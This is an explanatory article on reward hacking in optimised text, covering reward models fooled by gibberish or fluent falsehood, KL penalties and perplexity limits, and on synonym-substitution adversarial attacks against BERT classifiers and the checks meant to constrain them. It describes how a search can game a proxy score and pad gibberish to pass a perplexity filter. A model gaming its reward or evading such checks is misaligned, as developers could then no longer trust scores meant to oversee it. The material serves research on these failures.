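# Constraining optimised text to stay within natural language

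## Proxies, optimisation and constraints on text

Much of the text that computers now produce comes from a search for a high score. A developer who wants good summaries cannot ask a person to judge a million candidates, so the developer builds one program to score texts and uses another to look for texts that score highly. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the program optimises in place of the *true objective*, which is what the developer really wants of the text. People usually assess the true objective themselves or with a measure they trust more than the proxy. *Search* means any procedure that selects text for a high proxy score. Examples include trying word swaps one at a time; best-of-n, which draws n texts from a model and keeps the top scorer; and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely.

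Search often finds text that scores well only because of an error in the proxy, a problem researchers call reward gaming or reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to any proxy that ranks texts differently from the true objective. One common countermeasure leaves the proxy unchanged and requires the text that the search proposes to pass for natural language.

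### Three summaries of one notice

Suppose a town council announces that Mill Lane bridge will close to vehicles from 3 to 14 March, and that people on foot or bicycle may still cross. A program has to summarise the notice. A *reward model*, trained on human judgements to score text, rates three candidate summaries. A panel of readers rates the same summaries from 1 to 7. The notice and all the numbers are fictitious.

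| Summary | Text | Reward-model score | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Mill Lane bridge closes to vehicles from 3 to 14 March; walkers and cyclists can still cross. | 2.1 | 6 |
| Gibberish | bridge bridge March ;; thorough notice overall !! residents closure clearly bridge | 6.4 | 1 |
| False | Mill Lane bridge will close to everyone, including pedestrians, from 3 to 14 March, so residents should plan ahead. | 3.0 | 2 |

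The reward model ranks the three candidates in exactly the reverse of the readers' order, so a search that keeps the top scorer returns the gibberish. If a rule allows only plausible English, the search returns the false summary instead, because it scores 3.0 and the accurate summary scores 2.1. The rule cannot correct this second error, since both summaries are ordinary English.

Real reward models make both mistakes. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless strings that would score well on a reward model at the top of a public ranking. The strings they found averaged +43.78, against +17.48 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, and all 800 scored higher than the corresponding answer. Random strings averaged −3.42, so the model does not reward gibberish in general, and the high scores depended on finding particular strings. The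 search had no penalty for unnatural text, so the result shows what an unrestricted search can reach.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a fluent but wrong answer to a mathematics problem, wordy and laid out in steps, that a reward model placed at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored. True text can also exploit a proxy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reward for factual accuracy rises as a response adds more true claims that are irrelevant to the question.

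Plenty of bad text falls between these extremes, and a plausibility rule needs a cutoff somewhere within that range. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then optimised summarisers against it more and more strongly. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With further optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising while people's preference fell, a stage known as *overoptimisation*, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The summaries from that stage are long and full of misspellings and recurring phrases such as "pls halp", but they still convey the rough gist of the post.

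### Three causes of reward gaming

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three reasons a proxy may give bad text a high score. A plausibility constraint handles some of these causes much better than others. In several of the paper's experiments, a generator has to complete Sudoku grids written as strings of digits. Sudoku is useful because the true objective, a valid grid, can be checked exactly.

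*Noise-induced spurious correlation* occurs when mislabelled examples share a pattern. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on a million grids, of which 500 were invalid but labelled valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other grid in the data did. The reward model classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, but it also classified all 1,000 random invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. Reinforcement learning quickly led the generator to exploit this flaw. The mean reward rose above 0.8 out of 1, but about 85% of the generated grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the positive examples, without a reward model, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

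*Naturally occurring spurious correlation* arises when a feature that has little to do with quality happens to accompany good text in the data, even if the labels are correct. In a set of Chinese-to-English translations, expert annotators had marked 98.3% of the ellipses as free of error, which is reasonable because an ellipsis leaves little room for error. Pang and colleagues trained a translation model on a reward learned from those marks, and soon more than three quarters of its translations contained an ellipsis. The translations' overlap with human references stayed below its starting level, even though a penalty for departing from the original translation model applied throughout training.

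*Covariate shift* means that the text being scored differs in kind from the text the reward model was trained on, which makes the score close to arbitrary. In another Sudoku experiment, every training grid ended in 1. The reward model then wrongly passed 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, and 659 of 1,000 that ended in some other digit. The same problem arose in a summarisation experiment, where the reward was a classifier's estimate of whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens (words or pieces of words), but over 90% of the trained model's summaries had two or fewer.

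The gibberish about Mill Lane bridge is a case of covariate shift, because no annotator compared strings like it. The false summary could come from either kind of spurious correlation. Hurried annotators may have approved confident summaries without checking them against the source, or the better summaries in the data may often have happened to end with advice.

Staying near natural text helps mainly against covariate shift. Reward models learn from text written by people or fluent language models, so a search that keeps to such text mostly stays in the region where the reward model had training examples. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base model, and proves that a suitable penalty for departing from the base model guarantees a lower bound on the true improvement. A weaker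 correlation requires a heavier penalty. But the correlation is an average over the base model's output, so a reward model can track quality well across thousands of notices and still misjudge summaries of a particular notice. Spurious correlations are errors of this kind. They occur within the training data, among natural texts, and a penalty can slow their spread but not correct them.

Constraining text to natural language only partly helps even with covariate shift, because natural text can still be unfamiliar to the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes overoptimisation largely to responses outside the reward model's training data, and plenty of natural text lies outside that data. For example, "Bridge closed" is good English but shorter than anything in the summarisation data that Pang and colleagues used.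 They also point out that language models trained by imitation often give high probability to very short or repetitive output, and in one of their translation experiments repetition persisted even under a heavy penalty.

### Surprisal, perplexity and KL divergence

To enforce plausibility, a program needs a numerical measure of it, which usually comes from a language model. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *reference model* is the language model whose probabilities represent natural text.

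*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually occurs:

surprisal(xₜ) = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of 1.39 nats, and a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token, over a text of T tokens:

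perplexity = exp[(1/T) Σₜ surprisal(xₜ)]

If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their mean surprisal is 1.39 nats and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a text in which every token was one of four equally likely options. A high value means that the model finds the text unlikely. (A very low value can be suspicious as well, since nearly all long samples from a model have a mean surprisal close to the model's entropy and so belong to its *typical set*.)

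Suppose the accurate summary has a perplexity of 18, the false one 15 and the gibberish about 2,980. A limit of 100 easily excludes the gibberish but admits both summaries. The false summary counts as more natural than the accurate one, partly because of its stock ending. A reference model with the notice in its context may well give the false detail a low probability, but the effect on perplexity would be small. If the word "pedestrians" has a surprisal of 9 nats where a true word would have had 3, the extra 6 nats add 0.24 to the mean over 25 tokens. That is the difference between a perplexity of 12 and one of 15, which is too small for any sensible limit to separate the two.

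Data from Stiennon and colleagues support the same conclusion. When labellers compared summaries that all came from a model optimised on human feedback, they preferred the one with the higher log probability under the earlier, unoptimised model no more than half the time. The reward model, though imperfect, agreed with their choice 62% of the time. Likelihood is a poor guide to quality when all the summaries read reasonably well.

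Surprisal and perplexity describe a text. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two models. It is the mean log-ratio of the optimised model's probability π to the reference model's π₀, over text from the optimised model:

D(π‖π₀) = Σₓ π(x) ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]

Suppose the reference model can produce only the three summaries, with probability 0.6 for the accurate one, 0.399 for the false one and 0.001 for the gibberish. An optimised model that always writes the gibberish has a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. One that always writes the false summary has a divergence of 0.92 nats. Fluent falsehood adds less divergence because the reference model already produces a good deal of it.

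### Where a constraint can act

A constraint can apply to a single edit, to the finished text or to the model that writes it. Constraints on edits come mainly from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides the search for such examples into a goal function, a set of permitted transformations, a set of constraints and a search method. In the paper's example, a classifier labels the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence. The replacement is allowed because it passes tests on the edit itself, such as whether the new word is close in meaning to the old one and is the same part of speech.

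The same software can also test the whole altered sentence, for example for its perplexity or its similarity in meaning to the original. These checks do not depend on how the text was produced, so they work equally well after best-of-n, where the program discards failing samples and draws again. They also catch problems that tests of individual edits miss, since a long series of permitted swaps can produce a sentence far from the original.

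Constraints on the trained model act during reinforcement learning, almost always through KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues subtract from each reward an amount proportional to the log-ratio between the model being trained and its starting model. They say this keeps the summariser from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its output close to what the reward model saw in training. Unlike a filter, the penalty produces a model that stays roughly natural without further checking, but it can let some unnatural text through because divergence is an average over everything the model writes. In the three-summary example, raising the share of gibberish from 0.1% to 1%, with the other two summaries in their old proportion, adds about 0.014 nats of divergence. Hardly any penalty would deter so small an increase, whereas a filter on finished text would stop every instance of gibberish.

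### Hard constraints and soft penalties

A *hard constraint* is a rule that a text must satisfy to be considered. A *soft penalty* lowers a text's score as the text departs from what is wanted, so a high enough proxy score can outweigh the penalty. The perplexity limit of 100 is a hard constraint, and the KL term in reinforcement learning is a soft penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show exactly what the soft version aims at. If r(x) is the proxy score and β the weight on the KL penalty, the best possible model under the penalised objective gives each text a probability proportional to

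π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. A hard constraint multiplies it by 1 if the text passes and by 0 if it fails, so a text that fails has zero probability whatever its score. The two can be used together, and the table shows both applied to the three summaries.

| Setting | Accurate | False | Gibberish | Mean reward score | Mean readers' rating |
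|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no search | 60% | 40% | 0.1% | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Soft penalty, β = 1 | 36% | 59% | 4% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Soft penalty, β = 0.5 | 7% | 29% | 64% | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Soft penalty, β = 0.5, plus perplexity limit | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Halving β turns the gibberish from a rare output into the usual one. Its reference probability is still one in a thousand, but with the smaller penalty its score of 6.4 more than makes up for that. Adding the hard limit removes the gibberish completely and raises the readers' rating from 1.6 to 2.8. The rating is still well below the 4.4 that the reference model received without optimisation, because the false summary now makes up four fifths of the output. In this example, a larger β would bring the rating back towards 4.4 only by weakening the search, since the reward model scores the false summary above the accurate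 one whatever the value of β.

One weakness of a hard limit is that it does not penalise text just within the limit, so it treats a text with a perplexity of 99 the same as one with a perplexity of 15.

### The constraint as a measurement

A search can alter the gibberish string to lower its perplexity. The string has 12 tokens with a mean surprisal of 8 nats. If the search appends 12 highly predictable tokens with a mean surprisal of 1 nat, such as a stock sentence about contacting the council for more information, the mean over all 24 tokens falls to 4.5 nats. The perplexity is then 90, which is within the limit. The reward model may no longer give the longer string a high score, but the search can try thousands of endings and keep one that scores highly.

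This is possible because a perplexity limit is itself a measurement. It stands in for "a competent reader would accept this as English" just as the reward model stands in for "this is a good summary", and either can be wrong about particular texts. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. That is perhaps too pessimistic, since the move would be worthwhile if the constraint were easy to state and hard to exploit. The question is whether a search that optimises under a fixed constraint can exploit it as it exploits the proxy, by finding text that scores high on the proxy and satisfies the constraint but fails the true objective. The false summary meets all three conditions without any optimisation against the constraint. The padded gibberish would meet them only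 after some optimisation, and how much depends on the constraint.

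## Restricting which words may be substituted

Padding works only if the search may add words, which much of the research on adversarial examples does not allow. There, the search starts from a real text, keeps its length and word order, and may only replace a word with another from a list, called that word's *substitution set*. If every candidate meant the same as the original word in its sentence, swapping could hardly turn a good text into a bad one, so the quality of the result depends heavily on how the program compiles these lists.

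Most of these methods test classifiers. The proxy is how far the search can push a classifier towards the wrong label. The true objective is a text that readers would still understand and would label the same way as the original. If the substitution set is faulty, the search can score well by changing the text's meaning, and the classifier's new label may then be correct.

### A search over one sentence

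*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes the usual procedure and discusses the film review "I highly recommend it". Suppose a sentiment classifier labels this review positive with a probability of 0.97 (the probabilities in this example are invented). The search has five steps.

1. The program builds a substitution set for each word, skipping common function words such as "I" and "it". For "recommend" it finds "commend", "urge" and "advocate", and for "highly" it finds "extremely".
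2. It orders the positions by how much each word matters to the classifier. To measure this, it replaces the word with a placeholder and records the drop in the probability of the correct label. The drop is 0.45 for "recommend" and 0.06 for "highly", so the search starts with "recommend".
3. It swaps in each candidate and runs the classifier again. The probability of a positive label is 0.90 with "commend", 0.74 with "advocate" and 0.38 with "urge".
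4. It checks the altered sentences against further constraints, for instance that the new word is the same part of speech. All three candidates can be verbs, so they pass.
5. It stops if an altered sentence passes the checks and changes the label. "I highly urge it" does both. If no candidate had changed the label, the program would have kept the one that lowered the probability most and moved on to "highly".

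Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, write the importance of the word wᵢ as

I(wᵢ) = P(y | x) − P(y | xᵢ′)

where y is the correct label, x is the text and xᵢ′ is the same text with a placeholder for wᵢ. The rule for stopping or moving on is the one in *Breaking BERT* (2025), an attack on a classifier of tweets.

Replacing words one at a time keeps the search manageable. TextFooler, a widely used attack, changes about 9 of the 39 words in an average news item. If each of those 9 words can be kept or replaced with one of 30 candidates, there are 31⁹ possible texts, or about 26 trillion. A search that takes one word at a time tries at most 270 of them.

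Of the three candidates, only "commend" preserves the meaning of the review, which made the search less likely to choose it. A reasonable classifier gives similar scores to two sentences that mean the same, so a candidate that changes the meaning is likely to move the score further.

### Four sources of substitutes

*WordNet* is a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. "Recommend" can mean "express a good opinion of", with the synonym "commend", or "push for something", with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". PWWS, an attack published in 2019, merges the sets for all of a word's senses, which assumes that a synonym in one sense will work in the others. The film review uses "recommend" in the first sense, so "urge" should not be among the possible substitutes.

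*Counter-fitted word embeddings* represent each word as a vector, and a word's substitutes are its nearest neighbours (TextFooler takes the 50 nearest). Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so antonyms end up near each other as well as synonyms. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to pull synonyms closer and push antonyms apart. The method assumes that the distance between two vectors measures the difference in meaning. Each word has only one vector, so its list of substitutes is the same in every sentence and mixes its different senses. For "sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", the neighbours include "defines", "gambling" and "toys".

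*Masked-word prediction* does take account of the sentence. The program hides the word and takes the most likely fillers from a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill gaps in text. The method assumes that a word that fits the gap will preserve the meaning, but the model has no information about the word being replaced. In "Mill Lane bridge closes to ___ from 3 to 14 March", both "traffic" and "pedestrians" fit, but replacing "traffic" with "pedestrians" makes the sentence false.

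*Word reconstruction* uses the same kind of model but leaves the word in place. The program feeds in the complete sentence and takes the words that the model ranks highest at that position. This assumes that including the original word in the input will lead the model to rank alternatives close to it more highly. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) compared the two methods in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*. They observed that masking tends to give words that suit the context but may be far from the original in meaning, while reconstruction gives little besides plain synonyms and other forms of the same word.

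### What the sets contain

Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful attacks by PWWS on a BERT classifier that sorts news items into four topics. The attacks replaced 26,600 words. In 20.2% of the swaps, the new word was a synonym for the original word as used in the sentence, and another 3.8% only changed the word's form, such as a verb's tense. In 75.4%, the new word was a synonym for a different sense of the original. For example, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood now "analyzed his lineage". The attacks averaged more than six swaps each, so few of the altered texts can have kept their full meaning.

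The exact percentages are uncertain. Another count in the paper's appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same attack. An off-the-shelf program assigned each word a sense, and its mistakes will have put some swaps in the wrong category. WordNet also draws finer distinctions than many readers would. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three professional lexicographers assign WordNet senses to difficult cases, and the lexicographers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Readers would therefore not notice some of the swaps from another sense, but such swaps would have to be very numerous for most of the 26,600 to be acceptable.

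For the other three sources, Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had changed in the same news data and generated 30 candidates for each word. The table shows the average number of candidates of each type per set.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, another sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
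| Masked-word prediction | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| Word reconstruction | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

At these rates, a program would have to search four or five sets of embedding neighbours to find one synonym in the right sense, or twelve or thirteen sets from masked-word prediction. The last column may include some usable words, because a good substitute ends up there if WordNet does not list it as a synonym, and nobody rated those words by hand. The published examples suggest there are few. For "team" in the spaceflight headline, the embedding neighbours include "appliance", "computers" and "chore", and masked-word prediction offers "helicopter", "google" and "charity".

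The swaps TextFooler made on this classifier have almost the same mix as the embedding sets: 0.8% right-sense synonyms, 3.3% synonyms from another sense, 5.0% other word forms and 90.9% none of these. TextFooler draws on a larger set of 50 candidates and filters them by word similarity, sentence similarity and part of speech, but by this classification its swaps look much like a random draw from the embedding sets. There is no sign that the search favoured bad candidates over good ones, since about nine in ten candidates were already unsuitable. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless classed both TextFooler and PWWS as realistic attacks, against which a developer might test a defence.

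### Why a stricter similarity threshold favours word forms

One way to exclude bad substitutes is to accept only candidates whose word vectors lie very close to that of the original word. TextFooler measures closeness by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and rejects candidates that score below 0.5. Raising this threshold helps only if synonyms for the intended sense lie closer to the original word than bad candidates do.

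Chiang and Lee tested this by comparing right-sense synonyms with one type of bad candidate at a time. At a given threshold, *precision* is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and *recall* is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. Varying the threshold produces a curve of precision against recall. The area under it is 1 for a perfect filter and, according to the paper, 0.5 for a random one.

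The area was 0.980 against antonyms, as expected, since counter-fitting is designed to push antonyms apart. It was also high against randomly chosen words, at 0.900 for common words and 0.919 for rare ones. It was only 0.627 against synonyms from another sense. It was 0.433 against other forms of the same word, which is worse than chance, because a form such as "recommends" usually lies closer to "recommend" than any true synonym does.

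Suppose the similarities to "recommend" are 0.93 for "recommends", 0.74 for "urge", 0.71 for "commend" and 0.10 for "discourage" (again invented). A threshold of 0.5 removes only "discourage". A threshold of 0.72 also removes "commend", the one good candidate, but keeps "urge". A threshold of 0.9 leaves only "recommends", which produces the ungrammatical "I highly recommends it".

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, produced a stricter version of TextFooler that raised the word-similarity threshold to 0.9. They also raised the sentence-similarity threshold and added a grammar checker, so the word threshold does not explain the whole difference between the two versions. Chiang and Lee classified the word swaps that each version made when attacking the same BERT news classifier.

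| Type of swap | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Synonym, another sense | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Other form of the word | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| None of these | 90.9% | 42.9% |
| Total number of swaps | 49,510 | 1,227 |

The stricter settings removed most of the unrelated words, but much of their share went to other forms of the original word, as when "Chavez Recall Vote" in a headline became "Chavez Recall Voted". The grammar checker missed many such errors. Synonyms with the right sense remained rare, and their share of all synonyms rose only from about 20% to 31%.

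Some changes to a word's form keep the sentence grammatical. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a reviewer advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" changed BERT's label from negative to positive. Readers would still see a negative review, so the new label is a classification error, and a stricter rule about meaning would not have prevented it.

### Small sets and large sets

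Shortening the lists of candidate words seems safer. Their length varies widely between attacks. One based on a genetic algorithm takes the 8 nearest neighbours of a word, while TextFooler takes 50. Suppose that each candidate has a 5% chance of being unsuitable, independently of the others. The chance that a list contains at least one unsuitable word is then 14% for 3 candidates, 54% for 15 and 79% for 30. If a search tends to select unsuitable words, one per list is enough, so a long list can be risky even if nearly all of its words are good.

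Small sets also limit what substitution can achieve. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on TextFooler, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Many of the earlier successes were spurious, so the drop may not matter to someone testing classifiers. It matters more to someone using substitution to improve a text, because the best available wording may not be on the list. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) found WordNet synonyms for 20.7% of the roughly 173,000 English nouns, verbs and adjectives it looked up. Even with two large language models proposing further candidates, about a fifth of the occurrences it examined had no acceptable substitute. Most of these were names, codes and specialised terms such as "insulin".

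Allowing only synonyms can also prevent the search from correcting an error, however large the set of synonyms is. Suppose the search starts from the summary "The bridge closes to everyone", but the notice mentions only vehicles. Correcting the summary means replacing "everyone" with "vehicles", which the set excludes because the swap changes the meaning. A similarity threshold low enough to allow this swap also allows the reverse swap in an accurate summary, because similarity is symmetric. The proxy then determines which swap the search makes, and the reward model for the Mill Lane notice scored the false summary higher.

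### Substitutes from large language models

A large language model might avoid confusing a word's senses because it can read the word in its sentence. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried this with a program that gives a model a sentence and asks for 15 synonyms of one word that would preserve the sentence's meaning and grammar. Two human judges assigned the correct label to 89.1% of the altered reviews, against 78.3% for TextFooler under the same additional constraints and 90.2% for the original reviews. The attack also fooled the classifier less often, 53.7% of the time on one set of film reviews compared with 76.0% for TextFooler. A correct label is only indirect evidence about word senses, since a review can contain several odd words and still be plainly favourable.

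Many recent attacks still take substitutes from the older sources. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) takes synonyms from WordNet, as PWWS does, and *PivotAttack* (2026) takes the nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) rejects masked-word prediction as the main source because such prediction relies on context alone, but it falls back on BERT for words that have no counter-fitted vector. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a rival method that relies entirely on a language model, which is told to substitute synonyms and preserve the meaning. If the result does not fool the classifier, the method tries again, up to twenty times, and each attempt is another chance for a change of meaning to go undetected.

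The most direct repair, which Chiang and Lee recommended, is to decide which sense the word has and then use only the synonyms for that sense. Language models are now good at identifying the sense. When Philippov and colleagues gave models a word in its sentence with a list of its WordNet senses, the best models chose the right sense about 95% of the time. If that accuracy carried over to an attack like PWWS, wrong-sense swaps would become uncommon, where now they are usual. With six swaps per text and independent errors, about 26% of altered texts would still contain at least one word from the wrong sense. The real figure could be higher, because the models were tested on ordinary sentences, whereas a search soon has to identify senses in sentences it has already altered.

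Zheng and Shani built their sets of substitutes without relying on WordNet's senses. They intended the sets for training language models, but the procedure would also suit attacks. Two language models and WordNet propose candidates, and a third language model reads the sentence and keeps those that can replace the word without changing the meaning or the grammar. Unlike a fixed list, this method can accept a substitute in one sentence and reject it in another. For "safety" in "practice the following sun safety tips", the third model kept 3 of 43 candidates: "protection", "prevention" and "care". It rejected "security", which it had accepted in 22 of the 25 sentences with "safety" that it judged.

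The judging model is not consistent. Zheng and Shani ran it three times on each sentence and kept any word that it accepted at least once. In the sentence about the sun, all three runs accepted "protection", two accepted "prevention" and one accepted "care". Accepting a word on a single vote makes sense for training data, where a missing synonym is a loss. For a constraint on a search, requiring all three votes would be wiser, since this would leave only "protection" and avoid "sun prevention tips". Storing each verdict would also help, because a search could then not resubmit a rejected word until it passed.

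All three runs can agree and still be wrong. They all accepted "security" in place of "safety" in a sentence that called highway safety a top concern, though to most readers "highway security" suggests protection from crime, not accidents. Neither Zheng and Shani nor Wang and colleagues counted matched and mismatched senses among swaps chosen by a search, so neither gives a figure to compare with the 20.2% for PWWS. Their results suggest that language models can remove most of the crude errors, such as "lineage" for "blood". The remaining errors are more often fluent ones like "highway security", which are harder for any later check to catch.

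## Checking that meaning and grammar survive

A check on the whole sentence can reject a word swap that seemed acceptable in isolation. Developers of such a check must decide what the altered text should have in common with the original. Morris and colleagues found in 2020 that researchers had made this decision differently, so a high success rate could result from a clever search or merely from a lax rule. They proposed four requirements and, for each, gave a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

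| Requirement | Version that breaks it | Check by people | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "a winter's day" | Readers rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserve the meaning; the average should be at least 4 | Similarity of sentence vectors |
| No new grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" | Readers see both versions and say whether the changes introduced errors | A grammar checker, run before and after |
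| Overlap with the original | "a 5umm3r's day" | None needed | A count of changed characters or shared word sequences |
| No sign of tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee" | Readers sort a mixture of real and altered texts | A classifier trained to do the same |

The line about a winter's day is good English and differs from the original by one word, so only the check on meaning would reject it. "Gonna" keeps the meaning but would puzzle anyone who knows Shakespeare, since it was first recorded in 1806.

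Some purposes need only some of the four requirements. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar, whereas people who knowingly download an altered copy of a pirated book may care only that the meaning is intact. An edit that preserves meaning can still change the correct label. If a classifier has to separate modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label.

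The wording of the question also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They therefore asked readers whether the changes preserved the original meaning.

### Thresholds based on readers' judgements

The human study covered two attacks meant to preserve meaning, TextFooler and the older attack that uses a genetic algorithm. For each attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated each of 100 successful examples. The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both well below the target of 4. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer, so a rule needs to be based on many ratings.

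The altered texts also did badly on the other two checks. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules, found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, plurals after "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Workers shown a mixture of real and altered film reviews classified 69.2% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 19% of the real ones.

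Morris and colleagues then used people's judgements to reset TextFooler's thresholds. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From the answers, they chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. Keeping that fixed, they ran the search at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 of the resulting texts at each. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning had survived. They also used LanguageTool to reject any swap that introduced an error it could detect.

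Rating the search's own output was a sound way to choose the sentence threshold, because ordinary sentence pairs would not have shown what a search finds when it has to meet the threshold. The word threshold has a weaker basis, because workers judged the words without seeing them in a sentence. Most people shown only the two words would probably approve of replacing "recommend" with "recommends", although the swap makes nearly every sentence ungrammatical.

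The table shows the results before and after these changes, in attacks on a BERT classifier. IMDB contains full-length film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and MR contains single sentences from film reviews.

| Measure | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation of meaning, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.41 → 4.06 | 3.05 → 3.94 | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| Texts with new errors, according to LanguageTool | 52.8% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% | 28.3% → 0% |
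| Readers' accuracy in telling altered texts from real ones | – | – | 69.2% → 58.8% |
| Success against the classifier | 85.0% → 13.9% | 93.2% → 5.3% | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The stricter rules stopped the great majority of attacks, and the texts that still got through were closer in meaning to the originals. Most of the earlier successes therefore seem to have depended on changes that readers would not accept. But the fall in the success rate somewhat overstates how many did, because strict rules also exclude good substitutes. Morris and colleagues published ten random attempts on MR, eight of which succeeded under the old rules and failed under the new ones. One of the eight changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which the new rules rightly rejected. Another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept.

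### Errors that the grammar checker does not detect

Unlike the other figures in the table, the zeros were guaranteed whatever the true state of the grammar, because LanguageTool was used both to constrain the search and to measure the result. Grammar is also hard to check in MR, whose film sentences are all in lower case with the punctuation split off. Morris and colleagues note that a rule-based checker has difficulty parsing some of them.

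Chiang and Lee measured how many errors the grammar checker LanguageTool misses. They took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and changed verb forms by a rule that always produces bad grammar, such as turning a past tense into an "-ing" form. They corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per item, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors. It found nothing wrong with a headline beginning "IBM to hires even more new workers". If each report corresponds to one corrupted verb, the checker catches about 22% of them, and a search that introduces a single wrong verb form has about a 78% chance of getting it past the checker.

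This fits what Chiang and Lee found when they classified the swaps of the stricter search, 43.2% of which only changed a word's form, compared with 5.0% for the original TextFooler. It would be easy to conclude that the search had learned to make grammatical errors instead of errors of meaning, but the totals do not support that. The number of such swaps fell, from 2,471 to 530. Other types fell by different amounts:

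| Type of swap | TextFooler | Stricter version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 399 | 53 | 87% |
| Synonym, another sense | 1,632 | 118 | 93% |
| Other form of the word | 2,471 | 530 | 79% |
| None of these | 45,008 | 526 | 99% |

Because these are two separate searches, the last column only approximates the share of swaps that the new rules excluded. It still shows that the rules worked very well against unrelated words and least well against changes of form. They excluded a larger share of the correct synonyms than of the changes of form.

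The stricter figures show much more accurately than the original ones how easily synonyms fool a classifier. The surviving examples still need further checking before they can be used where valid text is required, for example as training data. Readers can rate meaning above 4 in a text full of wrong verb endings, because such errors hardly affect the meaning. Bad grammar would count in only one of the human measures, the test for tampering, and readers still did better than chance on it. If they again suspected 19% of the real reviews, an accuracy of 58.8% means that they recognised about 36% of the altered ones.

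### Why sentence encoders overlook changes of meaning

A *sentence encoder* is a model that turns a sentence into a vector, so that the similarity in meaning between two sentences can be estimated from how close their vectors are. TextFooler uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to compare the text around each replaced word, up to seven words on either side, with the same part of the original.

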